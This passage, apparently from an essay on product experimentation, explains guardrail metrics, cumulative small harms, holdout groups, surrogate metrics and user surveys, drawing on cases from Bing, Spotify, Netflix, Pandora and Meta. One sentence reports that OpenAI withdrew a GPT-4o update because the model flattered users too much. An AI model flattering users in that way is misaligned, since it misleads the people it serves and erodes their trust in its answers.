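A good guardrail metric needs a large enough sample, but it also needs sensitivity and directionality, which O'Reilly's *Designing Metrics* lists as separate properties of an overall criterion. A sensitive metric responds to small real changes soon enough for an experiment to detect them. A metric with a clear direction moves one way when things get better and the other way when they get worse.

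Bing's query count was sensitive, but it rose by more than 10% when the product got worse. Queries per session has no reliable direction, because it can fall when people find answers faster or when they give up. Sessions per user has a clearer direction in search but is hard to move. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* adds that in a well-optimized product, such metrics are very difficult to improve quickly but can easily get worse. This makes them more useful as guardrails than as targets.

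Analysts can estimate a metric's sensitivity by counting how often it moves in past experiments. To check its direction, they also need to know which of those experiments were good for users. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a collection of Bing experiments that experts labelled as good or bad for users. The experts looked at user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, because labels based only on those metrics would have favoured them.

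Such labels can reveal a metric that falls when the product improves. For example, a simple measure of search success counts a query as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. If Bing starts answering "time in Rome" at the top of its results page, users benefit because they no longer need to click, but measured success falls. However, experts can label an experiment as harmful only if they recognize the harm.

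### False alarms

The obvious response to a possible blind spot is to add more guardrails. But if each test for harm has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent tests is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three guardrails, 40% with ten and 72% with 25. With 25 guardrails, a change that has no effect will usually trigger an alarm, and people who investigate several false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm. Real metrics often overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat. A team can also demand stronger evidence from each test, but bringing the overall rate for 25 guardrails back to 5% without losing power requires about 2.2 times as many users.

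Non-inferiority tests avoid this problem because a change must pass every test. One that does unacceptable harm to podcasts has at most a 5% chance of being launched, however many other guardrails there are, so Schultzberg and colleagues conclude that teams needn't tighten the 5% level for guardrails. But harmless changes must pass every test too. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account of the same work, calculates that with ten independent guardrails at 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them only about 11% of the time. Giving each test 98% power would raise this to at least 80%, but would again require about 2.2 times as many users.

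### Small harms that add up

Suppose the audio company launches fifty changes in a year and each of them reduces podcast listening by 0.1%. In the test with 495,000 users per group, such a change passes about 63% of the time. With four times as many users, it passes 99% of the time. Better data doesn't help, since a loss of 0.1% really is within the tolerance of 0.5%. After fifty launches, podcast listening has fallen to

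0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951

of its original level. The company has lost 4.9%, almost ten times what it was willing to lose in any one launch, and every decision followed the rules.

An optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would deplete an omitted attribute in this way, a little at a time. The company could set the tolerance at 0.1% so that fifty launches lower the metric by no more than about 5% in total, but each test would then need 25 times as many users. A holdout group that gets none of the fifty changes would need fewer users and let the company measure the combined loss directly.

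Selection makes the erosion worse. Alcain and colleagues describe teams that keep revising and retesting a change until one version passes by luck. The number of launches is also growing. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, imagines a team that uses AI coding tools to go from ten features a quarter to forty. If half of its ideas are bad, the team must catch twenty bad features a quarter instead of five.

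Some companies are also automating the experiments. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that improve an industrial recommender system and judge the resulting A/B tests. The system blocks changes that cause severe deterioration, refers moderate cases to people, and monitors some other metrics without acting on them. Because these checks judge each experiment separately, small losses can still accumulate unnoticed across experiments unless someone also adds them up.

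### What Airbnb and Spotify report

Airbnb uses guardrails mainly to find conflicts between teams, since a change that helps one team's metric may hurt another's. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), which draws on an account by the Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, lists three rules for escalating an experiment to the affected teams:

- The estimated loss on a guardrail metric is larger than a threshold, t.
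- The estimate is too uncertain, for example because its standard error is more than 0.8t.
- On especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, there is a statistically significant loss of any size.

The second rule stops a team from passing by running a tiny experiment, but 0.8t is a loose limit. At that level of noise, a change with a true loss of 2t still has about an 11% chance of showing a loss smaller than t, which would not trigger the first rule. A harmless change has the same chance of triggering it. Airbnb could choose a stricter limit, but experiments would take longer.

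Airbnb's guardrail rules flag about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, Airbnb stops about five and lets the rest go ahead. PostHog puts the total at thousands a month, so flags are rare. These counts don't show how many harmful changes go unflagged, or how many of the five stopped experiments would have done damage.

For problems that appear quickly, Airbnb has a separate system that analyses results in near real time. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that its engineers limited this to the first 24 hours of an experiment, which is long enough to catch major faults. After that, Airbnb relies on slower, more complete analysis.

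Spotify launches a change only if at least one target metric improves, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric shows significant deterioration, and the experiment passes its quality checks. Teams that experiment on the mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025, must include the shared guardrails.

Rydberg states that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. That would be an impressive record for guardrails, but the same article describes the 42% as changes that either failed to improve their target or damaged something else. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* also says that the figure includes experiments with no improvement in the success metric. Guardrails therefore account for some unknown part of the 42%. The figure does show that Spotify often abandons changes its teams believed in. It doesn't show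 how often guardrails prevented harm, and it can't include harm to anything Spotify didn't measure. (Spotify sells its experimentation software to other companies, so it also has a commercial reason to advertise the number.)

### Harms that nobody named

Short experiments with guardrails are good at detecting sudden harm to the values they measure. A change can pass every test and still damage a value that the tests didn't cover. In 2025, for example, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update after favourable tests but soon withdrew it because the model flattered users too much.

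Guardrails can expose harm to values the company hasn't named if they measure broad signs of dissatisfaction, such as the customer-support contacts and uninstalls that Spotify suggests. People who are losing sleep, privacy or patience may all complain or leave, even if nobody at the company has thought of the reason. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that many experiments uncover surprising effects on other metrics. This seems to me the best argument for using guardrails to find unmeasured values, though it is weaker for slow harms than for sudden ones.

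Uninstalls are rare, so small changes in their rate are hard to detect. If 1% of users uninstall an app during an experiment, the sample-size formula gives about 490,000 users per group to detect a rise to 1.05%, which is one extra uninstall for every 2,000 users. A change that makes many people slightly worse off may cause far fewer uninstalls than that in two weeks, and those who do leave may take months to decide.

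Broad metrics can also improve when a product harms its users. More sessions per user is a good sign for a search engine, because people have little reason to return to one that fails them. But for a video feed that keeps people up at night, more sessions may be part of the harm. Abandonment would also fall, so both guardrails would pass easily.

Even a guardrail on the right value can allow a change that lowers welfare. Suppose the feed's owners measured sleep and allowed each launch to reduce it by up to 0.5%. In the ten-hour night example, when viewers watch for one hour and sleep for nine, moving 0.5% of their sleep to video raises welfare by about 0.024. When they watch for three hours and sleep for seven, moving the same percentage lowers welfare by about 0.008. The guardrail allows both changes because it measures only the lost sleep, not whether the extra video is worth it.

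## Long-running experiments and holdout groups

A product can lose its users' trust over many months, but most experiments end within two weeks. To catch slower effects, some companies test one change for months or years, or withhold every change they launch in that time from a small group of users. They can also deliberately make the product worse for some users to find out how much the lost quality was worth.

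### One change, held for months

Leaving an ordinary A/B test running gives slow effects time to develop, but they are hard to separate from the immediate effect of the change. Google's search-ads team had this problem when it tried to measure ads blindness, the tendency of people who have seen many poor ads to stop clicking on them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect is often much larger than the effect of this learned behavior, and shifts with the seasons and other system updates. Those shifts can hide the learned effect completely, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for them statistically.

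The team changed the design so that one group of users gets more ads than the other for several months. Then both groups get the same ads, and any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what the first group learned.

This method gives no results until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happens, the team adds a group that also gets the extra ads but contains different users each day. These users see the normal number of ads on almost all other days, so they have had no chance to learn. Comparing their clicks with those of the long-exposed users shows how much the long-exposed users have learned so far.

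For each of the ten changes the team tracked this way, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The long-term effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

### Holding back many changes at once

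A cumulative holdout is a random group of users who get none of the changes that a company launches over, say, a year. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, used to measure the combined effect of many experiments. Cumulative holdouts are well suited to detecting small harms that add up. The audio company's fifty launches together reduced podcast listening by 4.9%. About 5,000 users per group would be enough to detect that loss, compared with the 495,000 the company needed to test one launch.

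A holdout group measures the combined effect of many changes. It doesn't identify which ones caused a loss, since fifty small losses can add up to the same total as one large one. Engineers also have to maintain the old version, and the users who keep it miss any improvements.

Some companies set team goals based on the difference in metrics between the holdout group and everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists impressions, daily users and quality scores as typical measures for these goals, which usually cover 6 to 12 months. These goals give teams a reason to raise the measures in any way they can, so the measures become another proxy, assessed over a longer period.

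### Making a product worse to learn what quality is worth

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment in which Bing gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days between January and March 2011. The older algorithm scored about three points lower on a standard measure of relevance. On the first day, these users made about 2.5% more distinct queries per session, and fewer of their queries succeeded. But their sessions per user rose for three days before gradually falling, and the fall took almost two weeks to reach statistical significance. Bing's experimenters had recommended sessions per user as a sign of satisfied users, but in a three-day test this metric would have favored the worse algorithm.

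Over the whole experiment, users with the worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the control group, a loss of 0.335%. They did not abandon Bing at a higher rate, but those who saw the worst results began to use it more for easy queries, such as the name of a website, and presumably took some of their harder queries elsewhere.

Dividing the loss by the amount of quality removed gives a price:

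price of quality ≈ change in the long-run outcome / change in quality

Here, the shadow price of relevance is about 0.11% of active days per point. An experimenter who can vary a quality at will can measure its shadow price directly, whereas growth economists have to infer shadow prices.

Comparing two groups, though, gives only one estimate of how much a drop in quality reduces listening or other use, and that effect should grow as the value becomes scarcer. Checking whether it does requires several levels of quality. Pandora, an internet radio service, used nine in an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million listeners. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora varied both the number and the length of advertising breaks, so that the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average.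 Each additional ad per hour reduced total listening in the final month by 2.08%. The results lay close to a straight line, so within that range the fifth ad reduced listening by about as much as the third, and the effect did not grow as uninterrupted music became scarcer.

The effect of ads on listening depended on when Pandora measured it. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and about 0.07% by the end, and the effect mostly stabilized only after 12 to 15 months. If a manager were willing to add one more ad per hour as long as listening fell by less than 1%, a month-long experiment would show a loss of about 0.6%. The manager would approve the ad, but the eventual loss would be twice the limit. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which covers a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, also found that listening took more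 than a year to settle.

About 40% of the lost listening came from people who no longer used Pandora in the final month, 42% from people who used it on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days people used it.

Degrading a quality on purpose works only if somebody has already thought of that quality and knows how to vary it. It also gives users a worse product, which limits how much a company can reasonably degrade it and for how long.

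### How often the long run contradicts the short run

Short experiments would be nearly useless if effects often changed sign after the first few weeks. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed this. Most of them thought that such reversals were rare and that the published literature probably overstates them, because reversals are more interesting than ordinary results. Microsoft's experimenters wrote in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction had become significant in the other.

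Long holdouts also agree with short tests that chronological feeds reduce the time people spend on a platform. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, and after ten days their time on the site was down 3% and still falling. Twitter had kept a group on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 study found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides more systematic evidence from Netflix. It compares the launch decisions Netflix would have made after 14 days and after 63 days for 1,098 test versions from 200 experiments on its recommendation algorithms. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time, and no version that passed at 14 days was significantly harmful at 63 days.

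But most of that agreement was about which versions not to launch. The two-week method found 65% of the versions that deserved a launch at two months, and 79% of the versions it chose to launch deserved it. Combined with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

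The two-month result is also an average over all 63 days, including the first 14. If a change raised daily viewing four minutes above the control group's for two weeks, then left it one minute below for the next seven weeks, its average effect would still be positive. And 63 days is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's effects took to settle.

### Where reversals happen

The workshop participants said reversals are more common in signals of content quality, heavy monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. Games that push players harder to spend earn more at first, then lose revenue as the players leave. In pricing, Airbnb found that a short test can give an effect the wrong sign because of lead-day bias, which is related to the gap between booking a stay and checking in. This kind of error can occur even when no one has neglected a value.

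The content-quality cases are more likely to involve neglected values. Cunningham and colleagues collected accounts of two of these cases, one from a 2019 internal Facebook document and later reporting, and the other from a YouTube executive. Sigerson and colleagues add a Facebook experiment with notifications, which the company described in 2022.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
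| Facebook removes some quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a "minimal integrity holdout" | Impressions about 0.4% higher after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
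| Bing shows less relevant results | Sessions per user rise for three days | Sessions per user fall |

In every row, lower quality was associated with more activity at first and less later. Many participants at the earlier workshop had also found that low-quality posts tend to attract more engagement, especially posts about politics or health.

The notification result may still hold. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a system designed to vary notifications sends fewer of them and gets higher engagement rates. But dropping the least interesting notifications would by itself raise the engagement rate per notification, so this is weaker evidence than total time spent over a year.

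A simple model shows how long a reversal can stay hidden. Suppose a change increases activity by g at once, while lost trust gradually reduces it by L, along an exponential curve like those in Google's studies. After t days,

net effect = g − L(1 − 2^(−t/h))

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the loss to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report a half-life of around a month for the effect of ranking changes on a social platform's daily users. With an immediate gain of 0.4% and a half-life of 30 days, the model gives:

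| Eventual loss (L) | Net effect at day 14 | Day the net effect turns negative | Final net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +0.32% | Never | +0.1% |
| 0.5% | +0.26% | 70 | −0.1% |
| 0.8% | +0.18% | 30 | −0.4% |
| 1.6% | −0.04% | 12 | −1.2% |

A two-week test shows a net loss only if the eventual loss is more than about 3.6 times the gain. With a loss of 0.8%, the change looks good at two weeks but eventually produces a net loss as large as its initial gain. If the half-life were six months, that reversal would take six months to appear.

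### Predicting the long run

Companies can't wait a year for every decision, so they use surrogates, short-term measures that predict a long-term outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the outcome itself, which Netflix used. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to improve on. A surrogate index combines several measures into one prediction.

The effect of a change on the long-term outcome has two parts:

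effect on the outcome = β × (effect on the surrogate) + γ

Here β is how much the outcome rises with the surrogate, and γ is any effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. Standard methods assume that γ is zero. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain that this is a poor assumption for permanent product changes because they keep affecting users after the test ends. They developed a method that projects the surrogates forward one period at a time. In two experiments on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, each with over a million users, the method reduced bias by 59.8% on average compared with two simpler forecasts.

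The surrogate paradox occurs when a change raises a surrogate that is normally associated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome worse. Suppose return visits normally rise by 0.5% for every 1% rise in clicks. Clickbait that raises clicks by 2% should then increase visits by 1%. If it also damages trust enough to reduce visits by 3%, γ is −3% and visits fall by 2% overall. The prediction uses only clicks, so it omits γ, which contains the entire effect of the lost trust.

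Sometimes the daily figures give a clue. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN home page that replaced the Outlook.com button with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the extra clicks on the button fell rapidly from day to day, apparently because people expected the old button and were learning that it was gone. Microsoft stopped the test early.

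A company can estimate β from ordinary user records, but the result is often biased. People with more free time click more now and also visit more later, regardless of how the clicks affect them. When Goli and colleagues applied such methods to Pandora's records, the results suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

Learning from past experiments is usually safer. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of a recommendation system. They rate a surrogate by

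quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

where r is the correlation between a change's true effects on the surrogate and on the long-term outcome, signal is how much the true effects on the surrogate vary between experiments, and noise is the error variance within one experiment. Small experiments are noisier, so they favour surrogates that respond strongly even if they track the outcome less well. For example, a surrogate with r = 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8 scores 0.30, and one with r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25 scores 0.45. With 16 times as many users, the scores become 0.73 and 0.50, and the better-aligned surrogate wins.

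This method assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix chose 123 past tests for their similarity to those that its new metric would inform. But the resemblance can disappear once teams start to optimize the surrogate. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days. A team could then raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The old β would no longer apply, because the increase would come from a reminder, whereas in the earlier experiments it might have come from a better product.

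Optimization also favours changes with a bad γ. A team optimizing for clicks gets the same credit for clickbait as for better articles, and clickbait may be easier to produce. Sigerson and colleagues therefore insist that a company run at least some long experiments to check its surrogate. Google's ads team had only a few data points for its model, because each required a study of about three months.

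### Rare on average

There is a persuasive argument that short tests are mostly good enough for routine changes to a recommendation algorithm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that two-week tests could increase Netflix's testing capacity by up to 300%, while running about 53% more tests would make up for the good changes that the shorter tests miss.

It is less persuasive for neglected values, because the known reversals are concentrated in changes that trade quality for activity. An optimizer that can raise its score by lowering quality is likely to favor such changes, so they will make up a larger share of its launches than of a random sample. Even a low reversal rate could matter, because platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If one experiment in ten led to a launch and one launch in a hundred later reversed, 10,000 experiments would produce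 ten reversals.

The evidence that reversals are rare also comes from an unusual sample. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams typically end experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and that companies usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. As a result, there is little long-run data on changes that looked bad at first. Systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce, and nobody outside these companies can say how common reversals are.

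A decision can also be wrong when the effect never changes direction. More ads reduced listening throughout the Pandora experiment, but the effect tripled, which was enough to overturn the manager's decision in the example above. Whether one value has overtaken another depends on the sizes of the effects. A sensible policy would be to use short tests for most changes and long ones for changes that increase activity but reduce quality.

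### What a holdout leaves out

Almost all of these experiments measured visits, viewing, listening or revenue. Facebook and Bing could detect the damage from lower quality because users eventually became less active. If people lose sleep to a feed but keep coming back to it, a holdout that measures only retention will miss the lost sleep, however long it runs.

Pandora's 2.08% figure has the same gap. It measures the listening lost to an additional ad, but not how much the extra interruptions annoy people during the roughly 98% of hours they still listen. Twitter's 38% is ambiguous too, since people may see more posts in a ranked feed because it is better or because it is harder to stop using.

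A company can learn more by surveying its holdout group, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for typical experiments to detect.

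## Asking users: surveys and what they can detect

People who are losing sleep to a feed may know it even when their activity doesn't show it, so a company can ask them. Surveys can detect regret, envy, harassment and much else that doesn't appear in activity logs. But few people answer them, the answers depend on the wording, and answers to the broadest questions hardly change when the feed does.

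Cunningham and colleagues distinguish item-level surveys, about a single post or video, from user-level surveys, about a person's overall experience or attitudes. User-level questions vary so much in breadth that it helps to divide them further.

| Subject | Example question | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Was this video worth your time? | "Completely" to "Not at all" |
| Recent experiences | Have other people's posts made you feel worse about yourself? | Yes, in the last 7 days; yes, but longer ago; no |
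| The platform as a whole | Are you satisfied with Facebook? | A scale of satisfaction |
| Life as a whole | In the past four weeks, how often did you feel happy? | "All of the time" to "Never" |

### Tweets people would rather not see

Questions about individual items can reveal a conflict between engagement and what people want, even in a fairly small study. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

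Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier and made readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so on politics the algorithm may have been gaining attention at the expense of what people said they wanted. The overall average alone would have shown a small improvement and missed the lower ratings for political tweets.

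Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People may not ask to see views they dislike, even if seeing them would benefit them or others. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might avoid this problem.

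Survey questions about single items also miss harm that builds up over many items. A viewer might truthfully rate every video they watched in an evening as worth watching and still regret the third hour of viewing.

### Bad experiences in the past week

Meta ran a continuous survey of bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS, short for Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey. Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, reproduces Meta's internal guide to it. (Béjar was a director of engineering at Facebook and later a consultant at Instagram.) For problems such as bullying, nudity, impersonation and misleading posts, TRIPS measured three things:

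- perceived reach, the percentage of people who had experienced the problem in the last seven days
- reputational reach, the percentage who had heard about it from friends or the news
- intensity, how bad the experience was for those who had it

People could also answer that the problem had happened to them more than seven days ago. Meta included this option to reduce over-reporting, since someone who had a bad experience two weeks ago might otherwise say yes to get it counted.

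One aim of TRIPS was to detect sudden changes, and its dashboards showed how each measure had changed since the previous day, week and month. Measuring intensity separately was useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that Instagram found in 2020 that recent product changes had made bullying less severe than in a holdout group, but no less common.

Meta also measured prevalence, which is roughly how often people view content that breaks its rules, so the measure depends on the company's definition of harm. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Béjar described a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter to get back to the kitchen, left on her post about cars. It upset her but was not close to breaking a rule. He also wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, and that only 1% of those users had reported it. A team that relied on complaints would have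 missed nearly all of these experiences.

### Putting the questions to a holdout group

A rise in reported bullying might be due to an election or the start of the school year, not to the product. To find out, a company can ask a holdout group the same question and compare the answers. For a value that no log records, the difference between the groups may be the only causal estimate the company can get.

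In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a broader survey than TRIPS. Its internal report (Instagram, 2024), which became public as a court exhibit, covers 22 issues, from unwanted sexual advances to app crashes and too many ads. Each person was asked about five of them, chosen at random, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of the five in the past week. Asking everyone about all 22 would have produced a higher figure, though that figure would have included many minor annoyances.

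Instagram planned to collect enough survey answers to detect a difference of one percentage point between the holdout group and other users. If 10% of people experience a problem, this takes about 14,100 answers per group. Compared with the holdout group, fewer people with the current version had seen disturbing violent images or had trouble posting, but more worried about how Instagram might use their data. Data on visits or viewing time would be unlikely to reveal that worry.

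However, Instagram asked the holdout group only about issues that its teams were already working on. It learned how common the other issues were, but not whether its recent changes had made them worse. Neglected values are likely to be among those other issues, so Instagram lacked the comparisons that would have been most useful as a warning.

### Why broad questions rarely move

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction". General well-being did not differ between people who had the changes and a holdout group that went six months without them. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell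 by 2%, but general well-being didn't change.

An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd. Detecting it with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power takes about 6,300 answers per group, by the sample-size formula used for guardrail metrics. Detecting 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000. If Facebook divided its 100,000 people evenly, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. Its result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but a smaller one could still matter across billions of users.

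Even a large platform may struggle to collect enough answers. Collis and co-authors describe a 2022 survey of Facebook users for which the company sent 9.6 million invitations. About 1.2 million people saw one, and 53,166 answered the main question. At that rate, getting 157,000 answers in each of two groups would take about 57 million invitations.

Experiments in which people give up a platform altogether provide a rough guide to how large an effect a company could hope to find. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the others to stay off for only the first week. They then asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed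 or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average effect of the psychological treatments that Allcott and colleagues use for comparison. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the study's many other outcomes. A change to Facebook's ranking with a tenth of the effect of leaving would move the index by 0.006 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 436,000 answers per group.

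These figures probably don't measure the full harm of screen time. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them, so the experiments mostly compared each platform with other apps rather than with sleep or seeing friends. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, so participants may also have been unusual.

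### Asking for a price

Another broad approach is to ask people what the whole product is worth to them in dollars, which a company can compare with its revenue. Since 2013, Facebook has kept advertisements out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Nine years into that experiment, Collis and co-authors offered 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They told people that they would carry out the offer for some of those who accepted, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

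The median person wanted $31.95 to leave the ad-free version of Facebook and $31.04 to leave the version with ads. The difference was not statistically significant, although people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Value may still have fallen by the same proportion as use, because the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least $3.18. A 9.4% loss of value would have been about $3.00, which is below that threshold and within the study's 95% confidence interval.

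The two studies also show how much the choice of a broad measure matters. People wanted about $31 to give up Facebook for a month, yet those who gave it up for longer felt slightly better. Both results could be right, since the price may reflect news, events and contact with friends, as well as habit, while the emotional index covers only three feelings. A company that wants one number for welfare still has to choose between the price and the index.

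### Narrow questions give earlier warnings

Suppose a change to a video feed causes two more people in every hundred to stay up later than they meant to. If the company asks users about this directly, the share saying yes might rise from 20% to 22%. The company could detect that rise with about 6,300 answers per group. If each of those two people also loses half a standard deviation of well-being, average well-being falls by 0.01 standard deviations, which takes about 157,000 answers per group to detect.

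The harm is the same in both cases, but the broad question needs 25 times as many answers because well-being also depends on health, money, family and many other things. If the company collects 6,300 answers per group each week, it can detect the harm after a week with the narrow question, but needs almost six months with the broad one. A platform representative at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but raising general well-being is much harder.

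The drawback of narrow questions is that somebody has to think of them. A question about well-being covers losses nobody has named, but the answers usually change too little to reveal them. Open questions can help identify these losses. When asking people what went wrong on their home page, YouTube has included the option "Other problem". Instagram drew its 22 issues from many kinds of user feedback, including interviews, complaints and app-store reviews. Once enough people mention staying up too late, a company can ask its holdout group about it.

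How often a problem occurs can matter as well as how many people it affects. In Instagram's survey, seeing too many political posts ranked 12th of 22 issues by the share of people affected, but 7th when Instagram also counted how often it happened to them. If a problem began happening to the same people every day instead of once a week, the first ranking would not change.

### Small groups inside large averages

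Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change for all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them. If a change lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations among 10% of users and affects nobody else, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that takes 157,000 answers per group. If the company knows which users to check, about 1,600 answers per group from those users are enough. Even if it has to survey everyone to find them, it needs only about 16,000 per group.

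In the Instagram deactivation experiment, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, compared with 0.041 overall. The estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and not statistically significant. Deactivating Facebook also had a larger benefit for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not specified these comparisons in advance, so these differences are tentative.

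Dividing users by behavior is sometimes more useful than dividing them by age and sex. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. For a feed that keeps people from sleeping, the natural group to watch would be people still using it after midnight. The company should define that group based on behavior from before the change, because the change may alter who is awake.

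Subgroup figures are also easy to misread. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar wrote that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in the past week. He later explained that this was a share of only those who had reported at least one bad experience. Instagram's report gives 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

### Wording, silence and people who have left

Small changes in wording can produce different answers. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get answers below four on a five-point scale. A scale on which nearly everyone gives the top answer can hide a gradual decline. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from very good ones.

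A survey question is also less likely to reveal a new problem if a company chose it because the answers correlate with existing measures of quality, though that correlation makes it more credible as a measure of known problems. Several platforms tried out questions until they found ones that correlated in this way. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

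Many people don't answer surveys, and a change to the product can affect who does. In the no-advertising experiment, 3.1% of people without ads completed the survey after seeing the invitation, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. Collis and co-authors weighted the answers to make them representative, and their main result held with or without the weights. Weighting can correct for differences in age, country or past use, but not for differences in mood that the company hasn't recorded.

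Suppose 20% of users are unhappy with a feed. Unhappy users answer surveys 1.5% of the time and happy users 3% of the time, so only about 11% of responses come from unhappy users. A change then makes 25% of users unhappy and leaves unhappy users so tired of the app that they answer only 1% of the time. Now 10% of responses come from unhappy users, so the survey results improve slightly even though the share of unhappy users has risen by a quarter.

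People who have left are harder still to reach through the product. If a tenth of users rate a feed 2 out of 10 and the rest rate it 7, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 when the unhappy tenth leave. A survey inside Pandora's app would have missed the listeners who quit the service during its advertising experiment.

Collis and co-authors checked for this problem. The typical user in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and those with ads had been members slightly longer, so ads didn't seem to have driven many people away. A company can also keep a list of everyone originally in each group and email those who have left.

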